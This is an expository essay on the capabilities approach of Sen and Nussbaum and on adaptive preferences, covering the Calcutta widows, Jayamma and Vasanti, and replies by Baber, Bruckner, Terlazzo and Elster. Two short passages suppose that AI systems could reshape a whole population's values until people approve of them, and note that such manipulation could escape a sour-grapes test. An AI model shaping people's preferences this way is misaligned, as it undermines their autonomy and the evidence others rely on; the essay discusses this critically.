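# The capabilities approach as a standard for judging people who have adapted to their condition

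## What the capabilities approach measures

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people are doing, and what their society owes them, by asking what each person is actually able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a lecture at Stanford University in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Both wanted a better measure than the two older ones, how satisfied people are and how much they have.

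The central case in Sen's (1979) lecture *Equality of What?* is a man with a physical disability who is no less happy than anyone else. He may have a cheerful temperament, expect little from life, or believe he will be rewarded after death. He still cannot move about as other people can, and the help that would change this is expensive. Someone in charge of a public budget has to decide whether the man has a claim to that help, even though he is not complaining.

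A person has a preference when they want one thing more than another. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to limited options or bad conditions. Endorsement is a person's or a population's approval of their own condition or values, and the man in Sen's case endorses his condition. Welfarism is the view that how well people are doing, and what others owe them, depends only on their satisfaction or on their getting what they prefer. Sen defined it as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it, where "utility" is the economists' word for pleasure or fulfilled desire. Welfarists include utilitarians, who add the utilities up, and people who judge a state of affairs only by its least happy person.

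Sen took the man's case through three rules for dividing income, and none of them helps him.

- The utilitarian rule gives each unit of money to whoever gets the most extra satisfaction from it. Sen supposed that a disabled person gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as a second person, a "pleasure-wizard". If satisfaction grows with the square root of income (an assumption made here only to get a number), the rule divides 100 units of income into 20 for the disabled person and 80 for the wizard. A cheerful temperament raises the disabled person's total satisfaction but does not change what the next unit of money does for him, so the division stays where it was.
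- A rule that raises the lowest level of satisfaction would help a disabled man who was miserable. This man is not miserable.
- The American philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods", which include rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The man has the same primary goods as everyone else, so his disability gives him no claim to more.

Sen argued that if the man nevertheless has a claim, it must rest on the fact that he cannot get around. Sen called what was missing from all three rules "basic capabilities". His other examples were being able to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothing and shelter, and to take part in the social life of the community. He thought a person's pleasures can also count, along with whether that person is hungry, cold or oppressed. Welfarism is the extreme position, in his view, because it counts only utility.

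### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, reading or voting. It need not be strenuous. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) counts lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up.

The standard illustration comes from Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*. Two people are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has nothing to eat, while the other is fasting for religious reasons. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the fasting person could eat. A survey that recorded only body weight would not show this difference.

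An opportunity must be real, not just legal, to count as a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who has no transport to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Someone who lives beside the polling station but risks a beating for voting there also lacks the capability.

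An assessment also has to consider which opportunities a person can have together. A poor single parent in a country without childcare or income support can hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but not both. Sen therefore used "capability" for the whole set of combinations of functionings from which a person can choose. An assessor who recorded "can work" and "can care for children" separately would miss that the parent has to choose between them.

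The value of a capability set cannot be judged just by counting its options. A tenth brand of washing powder adds almost nothing, while the option to vote in a democratic election adds a good deal. In one of Sen's examples, eliminating malaria from a district improves the capability of everyone living there without increasing the number of their options. Losing options can matter even when nobody was going to use them. Sen imagined a person who chooses A from four possible ways of living, A, B, C and D. If the other three disappear, the person goes on living exactly as before. Sen thought it reasonable to say that the person's standard of living has still fallen somewhat, because choosing A when B is available differs from having only A.

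Both Sen and Nussbaum therefore make capabilities the goal of policy for adults, and leave it to each person whether to use them.

### Why equal resources give unequal opportunities

People differ in what they can do with the same amount of money, which is an objection to simply giving everyone an equal sum. In the capability literature, a "conversion factor" is the degree to which a person can turn a resource into a functioning.

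The usual example is a bicycle. The same bicycle gives different owners different amounts of mobility, depending on three kinds of conversion factor. Personal factors are characteristics of the owner. A person who never learned to ride, or who has a physical impairment, gets little mobility from it. Social factors come from the surrounding society. If custom forbids women to cycle, a healthy woman with a good bicycle still has to walk. Environmental factors include the state of the roads.

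Sen compared two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and buys and eats more food, but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Ranking the two by income, or even by food eaten, would treat the more undernourished person as better off.

Social custom can also raise the amount of money a person needs to have a capability. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that the clothing a person needs to appear in public without shame varies from one society to another. Sen applied this point to the measurement of poverty. In a richer country, where most people have better clothes, televisions and means of transport, the same capability costs more. A person there can be poor on an income that would be comfortable elsewhere, and poor in an absolute sense, because they cannot do an ordinary thing that people need to be able to do.

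Discrimination has the same effect, and Nussbaum (2003) writes in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that differences of this kind interest Sen most. In her example, where custom discourages girls from getting an education, it usually takes more money to teach women to read than to teach men, so equal spending per head leaves women behind.

The Carnegie Council's *The Capabilities Advantage to Promoting Women's Human Rights* (2000) points out that giving a woman money to build a shelter does little if she is too ill to build it, or if custom or law lets her male relatives take the money. Asking whether she is satisfied with her housing does not help either, because she may be content with very little if she believes she cannot hope for more. The capabilities approach measures whether she can in fact live somewhere safe and dry.

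### What Sen and Nussbaum wanted the approach for

Development economists had long ranked countries by gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a nation produces. Sen thought this measured the wrong things with misleading precision. In his 1985 lectures, which compare China and India, he showed that the World Bank's own figures for income and growth implied that India was 54 per cent richer per head than China in 1960, which contradicted every account of the period. He learned more from the figures on people's lives, though they were rougher. Chinese life expectancy was sixty-seven years against fifty-five in India, and about two-thirds of Chinese people could read against about a third of Indians. China had also suffered a major famine between 1959 and 1961 and gave its citizens poorer access to news. Sen saw no need to combine all this into one number, but he and the economist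 Mahbub ul Haq later developed the Human Development Index for the United Nations in 1990, which combines length of life, schooling and income. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, he worried from the start that the index was crude, and ul Haq persuaded him that only a single figure could compete with GNP for public attention.

Nussbaum wanted a minimum standard of justice, one that could stand behind the guarantees in a constitution. For that purpose it is not enough to say that capabilities matter. A government needs to know which ones it must secure, so she wrote a list, where Sen prefers to leave the choice to public debate. Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks what such a life requires. The 2003 version of her answer has ten central capabilities, and each item describes what a person should be able to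 do or have:

1. **Life.** Living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health.** Good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity.** Moving about freely, being safe from assault (at home as well as outside it), and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought.** Thinking, reasoning and imagining with the benefit of an adequate education; speaking and worshipping freely; enjoying pleasure and avoiding useless pain.
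5. **Emotions.** Loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude or justified anger, without a development stunted by fear.
6. **Practical reason.** Forming a conception of the good, which is a view of what makes a life worth living, and reflecting critically on the plan of one's own life.
7. **Affiliation.** Living with other people and caring about them, and having their respect as an equal, which requires protection against discrimination.
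8. **Other species.** Living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. **Play.** Laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment.** On the political side, taking an effective part in the decisions that govern one's life. On the material side, holding property and looking for work on equal terms with others.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum holds that practical reason and affiliation are part of all the other capabilities. In her view, a dignified person shapes a way of life together with other people, rather than merely following them or being shaped by them. Someone who eats well and lives long, but on a plan made by others, would lack something she thinks belongs in every capability.

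The list is general so that each country can fill in the details. Nussbaum's example is a free speech rule that suits Germany but might be too restrictive in the United States.

### The threshold, and what falls below it

Each central capability has a threshold, a minimum level that society owes every person. Nussbaum holds that a country that fails to bring all its citizens up to the threshold on all ten is not fully just, however rich it is. A government may have to prioritize some capabilities for a time, but it cannot make up for a shortfall in one with a surplus in another. A sports star with plenty of prize money who cannot read is still owed an education.

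The threshold is the same for everyone, including people with serious disabilities, so those who need more help to reach it should get more. Nussbaum rejects the idea that entitlements should rise with talent. She also assesses each person separately, so a good national average does not make up for a citizen being below the threshold.

The threshold applies to what Nussbaum calls a combined capability. This consists of internal capabilities and the political, social and economic conditions that let a person use them. Internal capabilities are trained or developed abilities, such as literacy, political skill or self-confidence. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she says a capability combines "internal formation with external possibility".

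Governments can fail to provide either an ability or the opportunity to use it. Some educate their citizens well enough to discuss politics but punish them for doing so, which leaves them with the internal capability for free speech but not the combined one. Nussbaum's example of the opposite failure is certain Indian states, where anyone may take part in politics but schooling and health care are so poor that many people cannot. Opportunity also affects ability over time, because people mostly acquire an ability by exercising it and may lose it if they never get the chance.

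(One word needs care. By "basic capabilities" Nussbaum means the inborn faculties that make later training possible, while Sen means the ability to do elementary things such as feeding oneself.)

### Two villages

The following example uses invented numbers. Ansa and Brell are villages of the same size with the same shop prices. Every resident of Ansa reports being more satisfied with life than any resident of Brell does, and nobody in Ansa is asking for change.

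| Invented figures | Ansa | Brell |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction with life, out of 10 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Yearly income per person, in dollars | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Adults who can reach and afford a clinic | 40% | 85% |
| Adults who can read a newspaper | 45% | 80% |
| Adults who can leave the village without anyone's permission | 50% | 90% |
| Adults who can vote without danger or an unaffordable journey | 55% | 95% |

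A welfarist ranks Ansa first, whether by adding up the scores or by looking only at the lowest one, because every score in Ansa is higher. Someone who judges by resources ranks the villages equally. Someone who judges by the four capabilities in the table ranks Brell first.

Suppose a regional government has one grant to give to whichever village is worse off. The choice of measure determines which village gets it. If the government compares satisfaction scores, the grant goes to Brell. If it compares incomes, it has no reason to prefer either village. If it compares capabilities, the grant goes to Ansa, although nobody there has asked for it.

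The capability ranking did not require anyone to decide how much a clinic matters compared with a vote, because Brell leads on all four. Sen calls this a "dominance partial ordering", in which one life is better than another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any. The ordering is partial because it does not rank two lives when each has more of some valuable thing than the other.

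Sen counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, and Ansa scores higher on it than Brell. If happiness is included in the comparison, dominance no longer holds and somebody has to choose weights, though they need not be exact. If the satisfaction scores are put on a scale of 100, which is itself debatable, Ansa leads by 21 points on happiness, while Brell leads by 45, 35, 40 and 40 on the other items, a total of 160. Happiness would have to count about 7.6 times as much as each of the other items before Ansa came out ahead. People who agree that its weight is lower than that can agree on the ranking, even if they disagree about the exact weight. Sen advises working with ranges of weights in this way and accepting that some comparisons will have no answer.

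Nussbaum would also ask who in the table falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold for bodily health includes being able to see a doctor. Then 60 per cent of adults in Ansa and 15 per cent in Brell are below it, and all of them have a claim, including those in Brell, which ranks first. Suppose also that the half of Ansa's adults who need permission to leave are its women. Then every man in the village can travel freely and no woman can, and a change in custom or law is more likely to remedy this than a bus service.

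Real countries show similar gaps between income and what people are able to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares South Africa and the Philippines using United Nations Development Programme data for 2010. Average income per person, adjusted for prices, was $9,812 in South Africa and $4,002 in the Philippines, but life expectancy was 52 years in South Africa and 72.3 in the Philippines. Filipinos had also spent slightly longer at school, an average of 8.7 years compared with 8.2.

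Capability figures are harder to collect than satisfaction scores or incomes. Researchers cannot directly measure an opportunity that a person has not used, so they mostly infer capabilities from functionings. Nussbaum does this when she takes high turnout in the Indian state of Gujarat as evidence that people there are able to vote, though she notes that a person may be able to vote and still stay at home. Asking people about their own condition can also give inaccurate results. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what people said about their health with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the answers substantially understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were. That gap need not come from contentment, since a person can have high blood pressure without knowing it, but it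 is a good reason for a health worker in Ansa to measure people's blood pressure as well as ask about their health.

Sen named religion, political propaganda and cultural pressure as things that might make a deprived person content. AI systems that advise people, talk with them, and select or produce much of their culture could have a similar effect on a whole population at once. If that population approved of the values it ended up with, its approval alone would not show that nothing had gone wrong. Judging its condition would require a standard that is not based solely on what the systems taught people to say.

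## Why contentment does not settle what deprived people are owed

The disabled man in Sen's 1979 lecture may be content because he was born cheerful. Contentment is a bigger problem for welfarism if deprivation produces it, because a survey of satisfaction will then miss the people who have been deprived longest. Sen and Nussbaum both argue that this happens, and most of their evidence concerns poor women in India.

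### The argument and its critics

The argument from adaptation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People who have long gone without something important often stop wanting it, or stop minding that they lack it.
2. Someone who has adapted in this way is satisfied and has no unmet preference for the missing thing.
3. Welfarism implies that such a person is not badly off for lack of it, and that nobody owes them a remedy.
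4. Some of these people are nevertheless badly off, and others do owe them a remedy.
5. Therefore welfarism is false.

The economists Miriam Teschl and Flavio Comim question how premise 1 describes adaptation. The philosopher H. E. Baber rejects premise 2, because a person can stop longing for something and still prefer it. Two other philosophers, Donald Bruckner and Rosa Terlazzo, challenge premise 4. Bruckner thinks many adapted preferences are worth satisfying, and Terlazzo thinks the same preference can be good for someone when judged from one point in their life and bad when judged from another. A welfarist can also accept the first three premises and deny the fourth.

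A few genuine cases are enough to make the argument work. How much it matters to a government depends on how common they are.

### The widows near Calcutta

In 1944, a year after the great Bengal famine, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta and asked people to rate their own health. Many of the respondents were widows and widowers. Sen made the results well known, and Nussbaum cites him for them in *Women and Human Development*. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, none of whom answered "indifferent".

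Some accounts give 48.5 per cent for the widowers. The figures would be consistent if 48.5 per cent was the total who answered "ill" or "indifferent" and 45.6 per cent was the share who answered "indifferent". In that case about 3 per cent of widowers called themselves ill, about the same share as the widows, and nearly all of the gap between the two groups came from "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective answer.

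Sen did not believe that the Indian widows he discussed were healthier than the widowers, because widows in India tend to have worse food and health than other people. He concluded that "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate" makes people express less dissatisfaction, and that utilitarians treat this lower level as the true one.

The answers alone do not prove that the widows understated their illnesses. Some of the difference between the widows' and widowers' reports may have come from the men. Nussbaum points out that people who are used to being looked after may be unusually discontented when the person who did it is gone. A widower has often just lost the person who cooked for him. Finding out how far the widows understated their illnesses would have required medical examinations of the same women.

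Later evidence on self-reports in India is mixed. The underreporting of disease that Onur and Velamuri found could reflect ignorance as well as resignation. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) identifies one published article that tested Sen's view on Indian data, by Subramanian and colleagues in 2009. They found that Indians with less education tended to report worse health than those with more. If deprivation reliably kept people from complaining, one would expect the opposite. Poorer people may still understate their illnesses, since the reported gap in health can be smaller than the real one. But the 1944 figures, though striking, should not be taken as typical of self-reports in India.

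Sen had better evidence of women's deprivation in the ratio of women to men, which does not depend on whether anyone complained. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he noted that there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in the less developed countries taken together. Within India the figure ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab to 103 in Kerala. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women.

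Some anthropologists observed that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might not understand the question or might answer by describing how her family was doing. They took this as a sign that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Sen replied that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she thinks about her welfare in those terms. He also argued that unequal arrangements often last because the people they disadvantage come to see them as legitimate.

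This can happen through bargaining inside a household. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two people who gain by cooperating should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Sen adapted the idea by using the gains each person *perceives*. Suppose that a couple have 10 units of food to divide and will have none if they fail to agree. If each values only the food they eat, they get 5 units each. Now suppose that the wife values each unit her husband eats as much as a quarter of a unit of her own. If she eats *x* units, her perceived gain is *x* + ¼(10 − *x*) and his is 10 − *x*. The product is largest when *x* is about 3.3, so she eats a third less than in the first case.

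Her perceived gain is 5 in both cases, so a survey of how well she thought she was doing would give the same result after she had lost a third of her food. Her concern for her husband is admirable, but it has also left her with less food, and her answer does not reflect that.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum's cases are more detailed than the survey, and they differ from one another in ways that matter for the argument.

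Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Nussbaum, she thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of what women have to put up with. She did not see herself as having a right that her husband was violating. She eventually left him, and she now helps other battered women report their cases and presses the police to act on them.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She would not let anyone hurt her physically, but she did not protest about her pay or her husband's spending. She saw both as facts she could not change, and did not waste energy being upset.

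The third case is a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water, but they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. After the government ran a "consciousness-raising" programme there, the women protested to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food, and when Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said that they were cleaner.

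Vasanti was never content with being beaten, so she is a weak example of contentment hiding a deprivation. She lacked the idea that she had been wronged. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh had adapted more deeply, because they had to learn both that their situation was bad and that they had a right to a better one.

The case from Andhra Pradesh is also the hardest for anyone who measures well-being by satisfaction. The women became much more discontented after the programme, so an official who compared their satisfaction before and after might have concluded that the programme was harmful and cancelled it. Yet the women were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

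### Between counting every preference and counting none

Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism is the position that all existing preferences have equal standing in politics, and that social choices should be based on some way of combining them. What she calls platonism is the position that people's wanting something is basically irrelevant to whether it is good. (She is not sure that Plato held it.)

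Nussbaum thinks subjective welfarism and Platonism both have decent motives. Subjective welfarists want to respect people and avoid imposing alien values on them, but they cannot criticise Jayamma's wages because she accepts them. Platonists care about justice and know how often power distorts what people want, but they have no reason to care that the women of Andhra Pradesh are glad of their clean water. Nussbaum wants to be able to criticise preferences and still respect the people who have them, so she gives desire a limited role in justifying her list of capabilities.

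Few economists defend subjective welfarism without changes. Most would at least correct false beliefs, and the women of Andhra Pradesh held some. Nussbaum gives four arguments for going further.

The economist John Harsanyi counted only a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Nussbaum asks what the right state of mind would be. A woman terrified of her husband is presumably not in it, nor is one who has been taught that she is worth little. But a theorist who requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth has already judged these to be good, without deriving that judgment from anyone's preferences.

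The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his account of rational desire. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated reflection on the facts without pressure from authority or evaluative language. He thought this would remove desires that a culture had implanted, such as an aversion to working as a garbage collector. Nussbaum agrees that an untaught child would feel no such aversion, but says the child might also have no aversion to cruelty and no passion for justice.

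Nussbaum's best example comes from SEWA, an Indian association of self-employed women. Its members watched videos of women like themselves doing new things, and gained the confidence to try them. Other videos could teach women to stay indoors or to accept being beaten. Nussbaum thinks we call the first change a correction and the second a corruption because we already value self-respect and economic independence, and she doubts that any purely formal test would separate them. A welfarist could answer that correcting factual errors is enough and accept whatever preferences are left, which Harsanyi and Brandt were not willing to do.

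Some preferences cause problems even when the people who hold them are well informed. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Both therefore prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. But if each may decide about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. Respecting both their shared preference and their personal freedom leaves no best option, because every option ranks below another. Someone who wants to protect private choices therefore has to disregard some preferences about other people's lives.

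The social theorist Jon Elster compared adaptive preferences to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distrusted such preferences because they form without the person's control or awareness. Nussbaum thinks this test rules out too many preferences. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it. Another of her examples is her own childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. She thinks giving up hope of adequate food or political equality is bad because people have a right to these things. Her version of the argument therefore depends on her list of central capabilities, since she needs a theory of what people are entitled to before she can say which adaptations are regrettable.

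She also cites the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who observed that feudal lords could rely on force, but men wanted women to obey willingly and used education to bring this about. People who helped to create someone's low expectations, and who benefit from them, can hardly cite those expectations in their own defence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that laws shape what people want, so preferences cannot justify the laws that produced them. Suppose a country forbids women to own farmland. Girls there grow up without planning to farm, and a poll finds that few women want land. If the government cites the poll to defend the law, its argument is circular. Sunstein also pointed to the "endowment effect", in which people value an object more when they already own it than when they could buy it. How much a person values something may therefore depend on whether the law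 first gave it to them.

Good laws shape preferences too. Educating girls will produce women who want education, but a government cannot justify the policy merely by pointing to that desire. Sunstein's argument shows that preferences cannot be the foundation for basic institutions, but it doesn't show which institutions to have. He thought a constitution should protect free deliberation, which is itself a value.

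Nussbaum thinks that even if welfarists found a method that always led people to want liberty, health and justice, their account would still give the wrong explanation of why these matter. Sen wrote that being unable to get the nourishment one needs is important in itself, not only because the person is dissatisfied. Nussbaum adds that if a society could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, what is good or right would still be an open question.

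This last argument is the most direct support for premise 4, that some contented people are badly off and have a claim to help, but it rests largely on a moral judgement about cases. A welfarist can say that we pity adapted people because we imagine being in their place with our own unadapted wants. That may explain some of the pity, but it does less to explain why we think an undernourished child who has never known a full meal should be fed, since we think so even knowing that the child expects nothing better.

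### Baber's reply: they preferred better lives all along

Baber (2017) replies in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that Sen and Nussbaum misunderstand what a preference is. They use "desire" to mean something a person feels, such as a craving that causes frustration if unmet. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after careful thought and with all the relevant information. Someone can have a preference without feeling anything, or without having heard of the thing they prefer. A student who picks Spanish because she does not know that Sanskrit exists may still prefer Sanskrit.

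Preferences also rank things. Baber's fox always prefers grapes to mice and carrion, and would jump for them at any time if he could reach them, but he has stopped tormenting himself. Baber describes Jayamma and Vasanti the same way, with the following rankings.

| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better job, without frustration | A home and necessities, without beatings |
| 2 | Her present bad job, without frustration | A home and necessities, with occasional beatings |
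| 3 | Her present bad job, with frustration | No home or necessities, and no beatings |

Each woman believed, with good reason, that her first choice was not available, so she took her second. Vasanti turned out to be wrong, because her parents' family took her back, contrary to custom. She left her husband at once for the option she had always preferred. The women of Andhra Pradesh also acted once they learned that their conditions could improve. In Baber's view, they had never preferred dirty water, and the programme gave them information without changing their values.

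If this is right, a welfarist can say that all these women are badly off without appealing to a list of objective goods, because their circumstances rank low in their own preferences. Baber also finds it patronising to tell poor women that their preferences are "deformed", and concludes that they need money and public services such as decent roads, electricity and policing.

Surveys about wife-beating give this reply some support. The share of women in Nigeria who said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. In Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many women had been reporting the local rules, and began to distinguish those rules from what is right once they learned how people live elsewhere. The surveys do not settle this, because the women may instead have changed their minds.

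Baber's reply works well for Vasanti and is plausible for Jayamma. It also shows that Nussbaum sometimes infers too much from a lack of complaint. But it defends *informed* preferences, and Baber, like Nussbaum, rejects the view that only felt desires count. An official who asked Jayamma how satisfied she was would still get the wrong answer. To learn her informed preferences, someone would have to offer her a better job or guess well whether she would take it.

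Baber also accepts that real adaptation happens, though rarely. Baber's example is the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery that gave Stockholm syndrome its name. Several hostages became attached to their captors, and one telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers rather than be freed. If her new preference would have survived full information, a consistent preference welfarist has to say that leaving with them was better for her. Many people will find that hard to accept, and such cases are all the argument from adaptation needs to show that preferences do not decide everything.

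### Adaptation that goes well

Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) challenges the idea that a preference is suspect because of its origin. Everybody forms preferences in response to what is available. Take a violinist who injures a hand, turns to teaching and comes to love it more than performing. Her preference arose because she lost the alternative, but it would be strange to tell her that her happiness does not count. Bruckner argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates them from the bad ones by whether the person would stand by the preference when she reflects on it.

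The violinist's case is no problem for Nussbaum, who says the same about her own lost career in opera. She and Bruckner disagree about someone who reflects carefully and still prefers a life below one of Nussbaum's thresholds. For example, a woman who cannot vote might have thought about it and be glad to leave politics to others. Bruckner's view gives a good reason to think that she can live well without voting, but it does not show that her government may deny her the vote. She would lose nothing she wants by having it, and she may one day change her mind.

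Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) adds that how good a life is for someone can depend on the point in her life from which we judge it. Some experiences change people so thoroughly that different things become good for them. Suppose a girl's village gives her no schooling, and she grows into a woman whose friendships, skills and pleasures all belong to a life that needs none. At fifty, she may be better off in that life than in an educated one that no longer suits her. Judged from when she was six, the educated life may have been the better one to grow into. Both judgements can be true, and Terlazzo argues that they hold under all the most plausible theories of well-being.

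It would be cruel for a government to break up the older woman's life to correct her preferences, but her contentment is no reason to keep her granddaughter out of school. They may also need different kinds of help. Offering the grandmother an evening class she can ignore would respect what has become good for her, while the child needs a school place now, before her own preferences have settled.

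### What psychologists found about adaptation

Teschl and Comim's *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (2005) compares Sen's and Nussbaum's claims with psychological research and argues that adaptation is more varied than the resignation Sen and Nussbaum describe. Psychologists use "adaptation" for any process that weakens the effect of a lasting change, good or bad. Adaptation can help a person recover and pursue new goals.

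The best-known study is by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, published in 1978. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed people at 2.96. The winners were hardly happier than the comparison group. The paralysed people were less happy, but their average was above the middle of the scale.

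The study was small and had no measurements from before the accidents. Richard Lucas had such measurements in his 2007 study because he used German and British surveys that questioned the same people every year. He followed 679 people in the German survey and 272 in the British one who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little over the following years.

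So people do not adapt to everything, and premise 1 should say "sometimes, and to different degrees". Satisfaction is therefore more informative than Sen's example of the widows suggests, because it often does reflect long-term suffering. But uneven adaptation can also distort comparisons between losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the ability to walk and living beside a noisy road each lower a person's satisfaction by 3 points at first. If people recover 80 per cent of the first loss and 10 per cent of the second, the lasting drops are 0.6 and 2.7 points. A government that relied on satisfaction would rank the noise as more than four times as serious, even though the first person remains unable to walk.

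Clark argues in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that adaptation also has serious implications for the capabilities approach that its supporters do not normally discuss. If a community decides by public debate which capabilities matter, as Sen prefers, people who have adapted to their condition will take part in the debate.

### Poor evidence and uncancelled entitlements

Sen and Nussbaum claim that contentment is poor evidence of well-being. They also make a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that contentment does not cancel an entitlement.

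The objections weaken the claim that contentment is poor evidence of how well someone is doing. Subramanian and colleagues found that self-reports can reflect deprivation, and Lucas found that disability has a lasting effect on satisfaction. Bruckner and Terlazzo give reasons to think that some people who have adapted really are doing well. Contentment is therefore some evidence that a person is doing well, but it is much weaker evidence when she has never seen an alternative, depends on someone who benefits from her silence, or does not know that she is ill.

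Contented people can be owed something even if they are not secretly unhappy or badly off. If an employer has underpaid Jayamma, he owes her the difference whether or not she minds. Similarly, a borrower still has to repay a loan that the lender has forgotten and is content without. The lender can forgive the debt only if he knows about it and is free to ask for the money. Jayamma did not waive her claim by staying silent, because she did not think she had one and had no reason to believe that anyone would listen.

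None of the four critics refutes the view that contentment does not settle what deprived people are owed. Baber thinks Jayamma has a claim, though for a different reason. Bruckner and Terlazzo write about what is good for a person, and someone can have a right to a thing that would not improve her life. The psychologists measured satisfaction, which does not answer the question of rights. Premise 4 would need a small change to rely on entitlement alone. It would become "some contented people have a claim to a remedy, even if they are not badly off."

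A welfarist who thinks that people's claims come only from their satisfaction or preferences will still reject the view that contentment does not settle what deprived people are owed. That view assumes that some entitlements have another source, and the argument from adaptation does not establish what those entitlements are. Jayamma's employer could accept that contentment never cancels an entitlement and still deny that he owes her equal pay.

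## How to tell which preferences are adaptive

Everyone adapts to circumstances. People who grow up far from the sea rarely want to sail, and most adults have given up some ambition. A government that ignored every preference shaped by circumstances would have none left to consider, so governments need a rule for deciding which adapted preferences to set aside.

If too few preferences are treated as adaptive, Jayamma's silence about her wages becomes evidence that women do not need equal pay, but if too many are, officials can dismiss anyone who disagrees with them by saying that she has adapted. Philosophers have tried to identify adaptive preferences by asking how the preference formed, what the person wants, whether the preference fits with flourishing, and whether she has ever had the thing she turns down.

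### Elster: how the preference formed

Elster's test applies to a change in what someone wants. He calls a preference adaptive if the person has lost interest in something because it is out of reach, as the fox did with the grapes, through a process she neither controls nor notices. He contrasts this with an autonomous preference, which the person has thought about and has chosen or at least endorsed.

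Other changes can look like sour grapes from the outside. Nussbaum reports how Elster tells them apart:

- Someone who changes her mind through learning is unlikely to change it back. Adaptive preferences reverse easily, as when a person prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to a village.
- In deliberate character planning, a person knowingly trains her own tastes. The philosopher Jessica Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, gives the example of a fox who accepts that he cannot reach the grapes and teaches himself to prefer a sweeter fruit that hangs lower.
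- In precommitment, a person deliberately removes some of her own options, for example by asking a casino not to admit her.
- Wishful thinking changes how a person sees the facts and leaves the desire alone. A fox who convinced himself that the grapes hung lower than they did would still want them.
- In manipulation, someone else deliberately produces the desire. A filter that looked only for sour grapes would miss this, which will matter when the influence comes from AI systems.

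Elster adds a requirement that is easier to check than a person's unconscious motives. Her wish to do something meets it if she is free both to do it and not to do it, because necessity cannot then have shaped the wish. A wife's wish to stay with her husband meets this requirement if she could afford to leave, but not if she has nowhere else to go, even when she loves him and would stay anyway.

Nussbaum's lost ambition in opera showed that Elster discounts too many preferences, and she gives a second example from basketball. A boy wants to be the best basketball player in the world, grows up short, and stops wanting it without ever deciding to. (She allows for exceptions such as Muggsy Bogues, who starred as a professional at five feet four.) The boy's preference changed in the same way as the fox's, and he was never free to become a leading player. Yet nobody thinks the career he now prefers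 is suspect. Elster's main examples were political. Feudalism kept people from hoping for equality, and the industrial revolution made them discontented in ways that turned out to be productive. Nussbaum thinks these cases differ from basketball because they involve a right to political equality, which a test of how preferences form cannot detect.

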